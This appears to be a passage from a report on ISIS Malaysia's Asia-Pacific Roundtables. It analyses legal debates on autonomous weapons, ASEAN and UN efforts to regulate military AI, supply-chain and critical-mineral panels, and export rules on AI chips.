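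### Can a machine follow the law of war?

Su approached the subject through international humanitarian law, the rules that limit how parties to a conflict may fight. She considered autonomous weapon systems the most worrying use of AI because no treaty specifically regulates them. In her view, humans must remain fully accountable for three obligations in any attack:

- **Distinction:** attackers must tell civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military ones, and may direct attacks only at the military side.
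- **Proportionality:** they may not attack if they expect harm to civilians that would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage.
- **Precaution:** they must do what is feasible to verify the target and reduce harm to civilians, and must call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions contains the most detailed version of these rules. Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand had not joined it by the time of the session, but the basic rules still bind them as customary law.

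Distinction is the easiest of the three to express in software. *How Can Responsible AI Be Implemented?*, another chapter in the book that contains Panwar's, describes a system that could attack only if it were, say, 98% certain that a person was a combatant. But the chapter notes that such a threshold might imply that killing two civilians in every 100 attacks is acceptable. It also says that proportionality cannot be turned into an algorithm on the current understanding of the law, because it requires someone to weigh lives against military advantage. A human could make that judgement before launching the weapon, but civilians may arrive afterwards.

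Su wanted developers to test weapons in every foreseeable scenario. The requirement is reasonable, but brittleness limits what it can achieve because the dangerous cases are often ones the testers didn't foresee.

Her strongest claim concerned the Martens Clause, named after the Russian delegate who proposed it at the 1899 Hague peace conference. Under the clause, "the principles of humanity" and the dictates of public conscience still protect people in cases that treaties do not cover. Su argued that states therefore cannot assume that whatever the law does not prohibit is allowed. She said a fully autonomous weapon would fail both standards.

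Many lawyers read the clause more narrowly. Michael Schmitt, an American specialist in the law of war, argued in 2013 that it is a safety net for gaps in the law. The rules on distinction, proportionality and precaution already apply to autonomous weapons, so a weapon that could comply with them would be unlikely to violate the clause. The International Court of Justice cited the clause in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons but did not conclude that their use would be unlawful in every circumstance, so the clause is unlikely to settle whether drones are lawful.

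Panwar objects on different grounds in his chapter, arguing that a human always selects the targets, by naming a particular one or describing a type, such as enemy tanks in a given area within a set time. The machine only finds what matches the description. On this view, no machine has the power of life and death, and invoking the clause "would not stand scrutiny". But someone who programs a drone to attack tanks in an area does not know which tanks it will find or who will be standing next to them, so the human's choice is less complete than he suggests. Panwar also argues that autonomy can save soldiers' lives.

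Panwar's classification is closer to Su's position than his argument implies. He places fully autonomous weapons that target people at the unacceptable level, partly to respect what he calls the spirit of the Martens Clause. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), whose definition of autonomous weapons Su used, has recommended since 2021 that states ban both these weapons and autonomous weapons with unpredictable effects. Their main disagreement is about autonomous weapons aimed at objects such as radars and tanks, which Panwar would allow under strict controls.

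On public conscience, Su could cite a 2018 Ipsos survey of 26 countries, in which 61% of respondents opposed lethal autonomous weapons. Opinion could change if the weapons made fewer mistakes than soldiers. Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center argue that AI may reduce how often targets are misidentified, and describe warning systems that can pause an attack when they detect civilians. But such systems help most when they assist a human, and they do not resolve the objection that a machine should never decide to kill. The Martens Clause is a good reason for states to write a new rule on autonomous weapons, but it is probably too vague to serve as that rule.

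Accountability is a partly separate problem. A state is responsible for violations by its armed forces whatever weapons they use, including autonomous ones. Convicting an individual is harder because prosecutors generally have to prove intent or knowledge, and a commander may have had no reason to expect the machine's error.

### What ASEAN has done since

Su saw ASEAN as a good place to agree on responsible behaviour by states. Its defence ministers took up military AI in Penang on 26 February 2025, in a joint statement published in full by ASEAN (2025). Malaysia initiated it, according to VOV World's *Vietnam initiates cooperation orientation at ADMM Retreat*. The ministers made four commitments:

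- to promote responsible use of AI and ensure that accountability "can never be transferred to machines";
- to narrow the gaps between their armed forces through training, joint research and technology transfer on agreed terms;
- to build shared knowledge, partly through ASEAN's existing bodies for cyber defence;
- to encourage the expert groups in which they work with outside partners to include AI in their discussions.

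The first commitment matches Su's central demand, and the ministers also recognised the need for safeguards on human control over the use of force. But they did not define autonomous weapons, rule any out, set deadlines, or adopt anything like Panwar's risk levels.

The statement is also relevant to the organisers' question about readiness. The ministers noted that their armed forces were already using AI for military purposes and that capabilities differed between members. The day before, Malaysia's defence minister, Mohamed Khaled Nordin, had said that ASEAN urgently needed to assess the gaps in how it understood and adapted to AI, as Bernama's *ADMM Retreat* (2025) reports.

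A network of ASEAN defence institutes has since proposed more concrete steps. The network's members recommend in RSIS's *NADI Meeting on "Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence"* that the ministers consider a code of AI governance and a regional centre for sharing information on AI threats. The chairman's report, also published by RSIS, lists over-reliance on AI among the concerns, a problem Panwar had raised in Kuala Lumpur.

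### Summits and treaty talks

Governments have also discussed the subject at a series of summits on responsible military AI. The first, in The Hague in 2023, led to a global commission that Raska advised. At the second, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a non-binding blueprint for action, but China did not. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the final declaration, although its commitments were also voluntary. China and the United States did not sign.

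States have discussed binding rules on autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. They met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in support of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). In a statement the same week, the International Committee of the Red Cross urged states to act to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force (*Autonomous weapons*, 2026).

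Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and New Zealand, led a push to negotiate the treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises Guardian reporting. The talks broke down shortly before 5 a.m. on 21 November. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", and that the parties agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose content and legal status they left open.

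The outcome supports Panwar's view that governments struggle to agree on autonomous weapons as a whole, but it doesn't show that his step-by-step method would work better. A state that objects to any negotiation can object to a narrow proposal as easily as to a broad one. Supporters of a treaty could negotiate outside the convention, as governments did to ban anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. China, Russia and the United States have joined neither treaty.

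## Chips, critical minerals and AI at the 2025 and 2026 Roundtables

Speakers at the 38th Roundtable (2025) and the 39th (2026) discussed technology mainly in relation to supply chains, which had a plenary each year. Neither Roundtable had a session on AI, digital governance or cyber security, but several speakers mentioned AI in passing, usually as a source of economic growth.

The organisers do not seem to have dropped a technology session while planning either edition. ISIS Malaysia's *38th Asia-Pacific Roundtable* (2025), a draft programme from three weeks before the event, lists the same seven panels that took place. ISIS Malaysia's *39th Asia-Pacific Roundtable (39APR)* (2026), a draft from 12 March, more than three months before the event, already has the five final plenary subjects. After the March draft, the organisers reworded some titles, added the guests for the fireside chats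 and replaced the foreign minister with the trade minister as dinner speaker. They may still have considered a technology panel before writing either draft.

### The 2025 plenary on China Plus One

China Plus One, the strategy of adding a production site outside China to spread risk, had come up briefly at the 2023 session. On 18 June 2025 it had its own plenary, "China Plus One: reshaping global supply chains". The organisers wrote that the trend was "particularly evident in the electronics industry, including semiconductors". They asked whether US–China rivalry was the only cause, whether Southeast Asia still benefited, and whether globalisation was ending or taking a new form.

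The panel met during a pause that Donald Trump had allowed for tariff negotiations. Eleven weeks earlier, he had announced tariffs on almost every country, including 24% on Malaysian goods. Semiconductors were still exempt, but the US Commerce Department was investigating chip imports with a view to imposing a separate tariff. At a plenary the next day, Ashok Malik of the Asia Group, a consultancy, distinguished between short-term tariffs that Washington uses to reach deals and long-term tariffs on particular sectors, such as semiconductors. If he is right, a trade deal could spare Malaysia the general tariff but leave its chip industry exposed.

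Simon Tay of the Singapore Institute of International Affairs was the instigator. The programme lists five speakers, but the summary by Rosli and colleagues attributes nothing to one of them, the Australian economist Jane Golley. The summary also does not mention semiconductors, although the organisers had singled them out. The arguments below are about manufacturing in general and may not fully apply to chips.

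Danny Quah, dean of the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy in Singapore, divided supply chain shifts into good and bad. The good ones are necessary, such as when production that depends on cheap labour moves elsewhere as Chinese incomes rise, or when companies rearrange their suppliers to pollute less. Other shifts are reactions to politics, and Quah said these lead to "chain washing" and "green washing". The summary does not define chain washing, but the term probably means sending goods through a third country to make them look less Chinese. Malaysia's government was already worried about this, and in May 2025 its trade ministry became the only body allowed to certify the origin of goods bound for the United States.

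The distinction is hard to apply to a single factory, because a company may open a plant in Penang both to save on wages and to avoid a tariff. One possible test is whether the plant would stay open without the tariff. Export controls on chips don't fit either category well, because they can force a company to move even when the old location made economic sense and nobody is disguising anything.

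Liew Chin Tong, Malaysia's deputy trade minister, argued that Southeast Asia could no longer grow by exporting to an increasingly inward-looking United States. He wanted the region to create its own demand by raising household consumption and building a stronger middle class. This meant giving up the "race-to-the-bottom" strategy of low wages and minimal standards. He also called for a regional industrial policy, with a shared development fund and joint supply chain strategies, so that ASEAN's members could bargain together and move into higher-value production.

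Raising demand at home would help the chip industry only slowly. Malaysia's packaging plants depend on foreign customers, so a richer Malaysian middle class would add little to their orders. Regional trade is also weak. Only about a fifth of ASEAN's trade is between its own members, and that share has not grown in two decades. Bargaining together is the more promising half of Liew's plan, but the members compete for the same factories. Malaysia acted alone in March 2025, when it agreed to pay the British chip designer Arm $250 million over ten years for designs and training.

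Di Dongsheng of Renmin University in Beijing also thought the problem was a shortage of buyers, particularly in developing countries. He was responding to Western governments' complaints about Chinese "overcapacity", meaning that China makes more solar panels, electric cars and similar goods than markets can absorb and sells the surplus cheaply abroad. Di proposed rebalancing trade so that countries shared the burdens and benefits of surplus economies more fairly, and giving emerging economies a role in writing the rules.

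Poorer countries could use more solar panels than they can afford, but some of the missing demand is in China itself, where households consume only about 40% of national output, a low share by international standards. Beijing could raise that share without waiting for a new trade system. Di and Liew also agree less than they seem to. Liew wanted Southeast Asian customers for Southeast Asian factories, and if those customers buy cheaper Chinese goods instead, that would ease Di's problem but worsen Liew's. The same could happen with older types of chip, which Chinese producers have been making in fast-growing numbers.

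Volker Perthes of the German Institute for International and Security Affairs said that ASEAN should set norms as well as make things. He called the European Union and ASEAN natural partners. He acknowledged that European environmental rules are expensive for exporters to follow, but said the rules could also bring exporters technology and a larger share of a product's value.

The European example shows that setting norms depends heavily on law. European rules spread abroad because the EU can keep non-compliant products out of a large single market. ASEAN has no comparable power over its members, and its guide to AI governance and ethics, which its digital ministers endorsed in February 2024, is voluntary. Perthes suggested that ASEAN could learn from European integration, but to do so its governments may have to give up some control over their own markets, which they have long resisted.

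The panel's most specific idea on technology was an ASEAN technology fund. The summary lists it among several proposals but doesn't include who proposed it, who would pay for it or what it would buy. It may be a version of Liew's development fund. As a precedent, ASEAN members and the Asian Development Bank set up an infrastructure fund in 2011 with about $485 million in capital. A similar sum would not pay for an advanced chip factory, which can cost more than $10 billion, but it could support training, chip design or shared computing facilities.

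According to the summary, the speakers agreed that ASEAN's members should stop being "plus ones" and take a leading role in economic integration. The clearest answer to the organisers' question about the end of globalisation came from another session that afternoon. Giuseppe Gabusi of the University of Turin said that globalisation based on American dominance was over but that globalisation itself would continue, because global value chains made a complete separation of economies virtually impossible. This is limited reassurance for the chip industry, because the US controls cover only a small part of trade with China but can badly damage particular firms without any general separation.

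### Mentions of AI in 2025

The 2025 speeches contain more about AI than the panels do, but seldom more than a sentence at a time. In his keynote, Anwar Ibrahim listed "the exponential surge of Artificial Intelligence" with digital transformation and the energy transition as future sources of growth. Simon Fellows, Australia's chargé d'affaires, said his country was deepening its cooperation with Southeast Asia in areas including responsible AI and a regional power grid. Neither described an AI policy or project.

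The Chinese ambassador, Ouyang Yujing, also listed AI among new areas for growth. He spoke more about restrictions on technology, accusing an unnamed country of building "small yards with high fences" and breaking supply chains. The phrase came from Biden administration officials, who had used "small yard, high fence" to reassure other countries that they would strictly guard a few technologies and leave the rest of trade alone. The restrictions still have little effect on most Malaysian exporters, but AI chips are a central target.

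Rafael Daerr, the EU's ambassador, mentioned AI most often. He said Europe needed to invest in advanced systems, including military AI, and that a trade agreement with Malaysia could help in AI, semiconductors and high-performance computing. Talks on the agreement were due to restart within two weeks. He also advised his audience not to depend too much on any one partner. That is sensible advice for buyers of AI chips, but it is hard to follow while Nvidia, an American company, supplies most of the world's best ones.

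Only two speakers treated technology mainly as a danger. The foreign minister, Mohamad Hasan, listed "the constantly evolving dangers of unregulated tech" alongside climate change as a threat to humanity, but did not name AI. At the plenary on war and peace, Suzannah Jessep of the Asia New Zealand Foundation said that AI, space, undersea and grey-zone tactics were making conflicts more complex and that states were barely avoiding full-scale war. Panwar's risk hierarchy had left grey-zone operations aside. The summary gives Jessep's point in one sentence, without an example or a recommendation for governments.

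### Critical minerals in 2026

Bernama reported that the organisers built the 2026 programme around four "strategic fault lines": relations between China and India, ASEAN's resilience, nuclear security, and critical minerals and supply chains. AI was not one of the four, but the plenary on minerals addressed the chip dispute from the raw materials side. Governments call a mineral critical if their economies or armed forces depend on it and the supply could fail.

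Several of these minerals go into chips or the machines that make them. Manufacturers use gallium in radio and power chips, and coat the inside of some etching machines with a compound of yttrium, one of the 17 metals known as rare earths. China produces almost all of the world's gallium and refines about 90% of the world's rare earths. It began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in 2023, banned sales of both to the United States in December 2024, and began requiring licences for seven rare earths, including yttrium, in April 2025.

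In October 2025 China went further and announced that it would require licences for some foreign-made goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. Officials would examine applications for advanced chips case by case. The method resembles American controls on foreign-made chips. After Trump and Xi Jinping met at the end of that month, Beijing agreed to suspend the rule for a year. Without the suspension, a plant in Penang could have needed permission from Washington because of the tools used to make a chip and from Beijing because of the metals in it.

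In ISIS Malaysia's programme, the organisers asked the plenary whether export controls, stockpiling and "friend-shoring" (moving supply chains to friendly countries) would split the world into two parallel supply systems. They also asked how this would affect producers and importers, and which policies could make supply more secure without making industry less competitive.

Kai Ostwald of the University of British Columbia was the instigator. Hayley Channer, who used to work in Australia's defence department, runs a programme on economic security at the University of Sydney, and Marc Mealy is head of research at the US-ASEAN Business Council, which represents American companies. The third speaker, Sia Hok Kiang, is chief executive of Malaco Mining, a Malaysian company. No one on the panel came from a Chinese institution, a notable gap in a discussion of Chinese export controls. The organisers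 had avoided this gap the year before by inviting Di. Unlike the 2023 panel on chips, however, this one included an industrialist with direct experience.

Sia works on rare earths in clay. The metals cling loosely to the clay, so miners can wash them out with a salt solution. Producers usually then turn them into a mixed carbonate and send it to a refinery, which separates the individual metals. Sia is trying to skip the carbonate and separate the oxides directly from what the mine produces. He aims to make Malaysia a supplier of purified heavy rare earths, the scarcer group used in heat-resistant magnets.

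This applies Liew's argument about more valuable production to mining. Anwar's government had taken the same view in 2023, when it announced a ban on exporting unprocessed rare earths. The ban is also an export control, so Malaysia can hardly object in principle when China uses its minerals to keep industry at home. The two policies differ mainly in scale, since China has enough market share to cut off another country's factories and Malaysia does not.

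The programme lists the panellists but not what they said, and news coverage of the 39th Roundtable was mostly about the speeches, so it is impossible to say whether the panellists expected two separate supply systems. Parts of the trade would be hard to split quickly, because new refineries take years to build and the countries that want them buy from China in the meantime.

In their text for a fireside chat that day, "Navigating Asia's economic future", the organisers also cited "technological fragmentation" as a reason confidence in an "Asian century" had weakened, along with supply chain disruption and the growing treatment of trade as a security matter. Such fragmentation leaves countries with separate chips, software and standards that don't work well together. The guest was Zhang Jun, secretary-general of the Boao Forum for Asia and China's ambassador to the United Nations from 2019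 to 2024. The half-hour conversation was about Asia's whole economy, so it could not have left much room for technology.

The same day, Anwar said Malaysia would continue to work closely with the Boao Forum in several fields, including AI and digital transformation, according to The Star's *Malaysia to enhance cooperation with BFA in various fields, says PM* (2026). Because the forum was a Roundtable partner that year, his remark is some evidence that AI came up in the contacts around the conference, although it was not on the programme.

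At least two of the 2026 panellists had expertise in technology but spoke on panels whose published questions did not mention AI or chips. Julia Macdonald, who spoke at the plenary on nuclear weapons, co-wrote a book on the origins of America's autonomous weapons. Angeline Tan of ISIS Malaysia, who spoke on the world order, studies how the US–China technology rivalry affects Southeast Asia's chip industry.

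### Anwar's sovereign cloud and Kao's closing address

Two news reports of Anwar's 2026 keynote focus on foreign policy and do not mention AI. The Star's *PM* (2026) quotes him calling economic diversification "a national necessity" and saying that Malaysia takes positions but not sides. Xinhua's *Malaysia will maintain independent, neutral foreign policy* (2026) reports that he named cyber threats, climate change, pandemics and food security as problems that no country could solve alone.

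Anwar was more specific about technology when he took questions. Asked how Malaysia and its neighbours could act independently as they came to depend on digital infrastructure, he said Malaysia needed a "sovereign cloud", a computing service under its own control, for critical security and personal data, according to Bernama's *Malaysia Needs Sovereign Cloud To Safeguard Critical Security And Personal Data* (2026). He wanted the country to stay open to foreign digital investment and accepted that this limited how much any firewall could protect.

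His reason was the CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law that lets US authorities use a warrant or similar legal order to make a company under American jurisdiction hand over data it controls, even if the data is on a server abroad. Anwar said the law lets American companies take all the data they want from the countries where they invest, which it does not. His worry is still fair, because a Malaysian ministry that stores its files with an American provider cannot be sure that a US court will never order the provider to hand them over.

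Malaysia can gain control over its data more easily than over the technology that processes it. A sovereign cloud would not help if an American firm ran it, because the firm could still receive a US order. A Malaysian operator would reduce that risk but would probably still need American chips, at least for AI, and Washington decides who may buy those. China's Huawei sells alternative chips, but using them brings other problems. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would use Huawei's AI chips in a national project, and her office withdrew the remarks a day later.

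At the 2026 Roundtable, ASEAN Secretary-General Kao Kim Hourn said the most about AI itself, in two short passages of his closing address. He said AI was beginning to transform economies and societies rapidly, while many of its long-term implications remained unclear. Later he called for constant training to prepare ASEAN's citizens for AI and other new technologies. He said technology extends what people can do and "does not, and should not, stand in for them".

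This is too optimistic as a description, since AI already does some work that companies used to pay people for. Achieving it as an aim would take more than training, which helps workers whose jobs change. A government that wants to stop technology replacing people would also need policies on employment or on how companies use AI, and Kao proposed none. He also warned that ASEAN's future could not rest on being "a way-station or intermediary for the ambitions of others", a complaint much like the 2025 panel's about "plus ones". Bernama's *Malaysia To Continue Playing Constructive Role In Strengthening ASEAN* reports a Facebook post in which Anwar said he and Kao had discussed advances in AI when they met after the keynote.

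### The rules on AI chips

While the Roundtable discussed where companies make their products, governments were arguing about who could use AI chips, and Malaysia was central to that argument. American officials suspected that chips were reaching China through Malaysia, whose southern state of Johor has become one of Asia's fastest-growing locations for data centres. In February 2025, prosecutors in Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that had gone to Malaysia and may have contained restricted Nvidia chips.

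On 14 July 2025, less than four weeks after the 38th Roundtable, Malaysia's trade ministry announced that anyone exporting high-performance American AI chips or moving them through the country needed a permit. The ministry relied on a clause in the Strategic Trade Act of 2010 that covers goods not on the official control list. Under that clause, exporters must notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance if they know or suspect that someone will misuse the goods. The ministry said it was still considering whether to add the chips to the list.

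The permit rule covers chips that leave Malaysia, but a Chinese company can use chips there without taking them out of the country. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025, a few days before the Roundtable, that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives. They planned to use the data on the drives to train AI models at a local data centre. A company can also rent the computing power over the internet without sending anyone.

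The US government addressed this in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month. Malaysia's permit rule applied to the movement of physical chips, whereas the US rule also depends on who the data centre's customers are.

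The 2025 and 2026 sessions offer little guidance on this dispute because they treated technology as goods that cross borders. Quah's test for good and bad shifts is about factories that have moved, and Liew's regional industrial policy is about what the region makes, but rented computing involves no factory and no shipment. A Malaysian data centre with many Chinese customers may now have to obtain a US licence, give up some of those customers or do without the best American chips. This comes closer to the forced choice Anwar described in 2023 than most of Malaysia's trade has.

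The issue was already visible by the 2025 plenary, though it would be unfair to fault the panellists for not discussing rules that did not exist yet. In January that year the Biden administration had issued a rule that would have limited the number of AI chips most countries, including Malaysia, could buy, and the Trump administration withdrew it in May. Xinhua's *Malaysian official urges WTO reforms to reflect new economic realities* (2026) covers the following year's dinner speech by Johari Abdul Ghani, the minister responsible for the permit rule. It reports that he spoke about diversifying trade and keeping the World Trade Organization relevant, and does not mention chips.

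### ISIS Malaysia's other work on AI

ISIS Malaysia has dealt with AI more directly outside the Roundtable. It held a forum on AI governance in 2024 and produced a white paper on the subject. Its other work on AI includes "Untangling the algorithm" and a conference called "Realising an AI nation", a title similar to the Malaysian government's aim for the country to become an AI nation by 2030.

The institute may have left AI to these events and kept the Roundtable for diplomacy and security, because officials and companies working on national AI policy are a different audience from the foreign policy specialists who come to the Roundtable. But the institute held its forum on AI governance in the same year as the Roundtable's session on military AI, so it did not treat the two as alternatives then.

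Competition for space in the programme is at least as likely an explanation. The two concurrent sessions in 2025 covered maritime security and cooperation in small groups of states, and there were no concurrent sessions in 2026. Malaysia's year as chair of ASEAN probably also influenced the 2025 programme. ISIS Malaysia's *Activity report 2025* (2026) describes the chairmanship as closely tied to the institute's work, and the 2025 plenaries included one on Southeast Asia's leaders and one on Myanmar.
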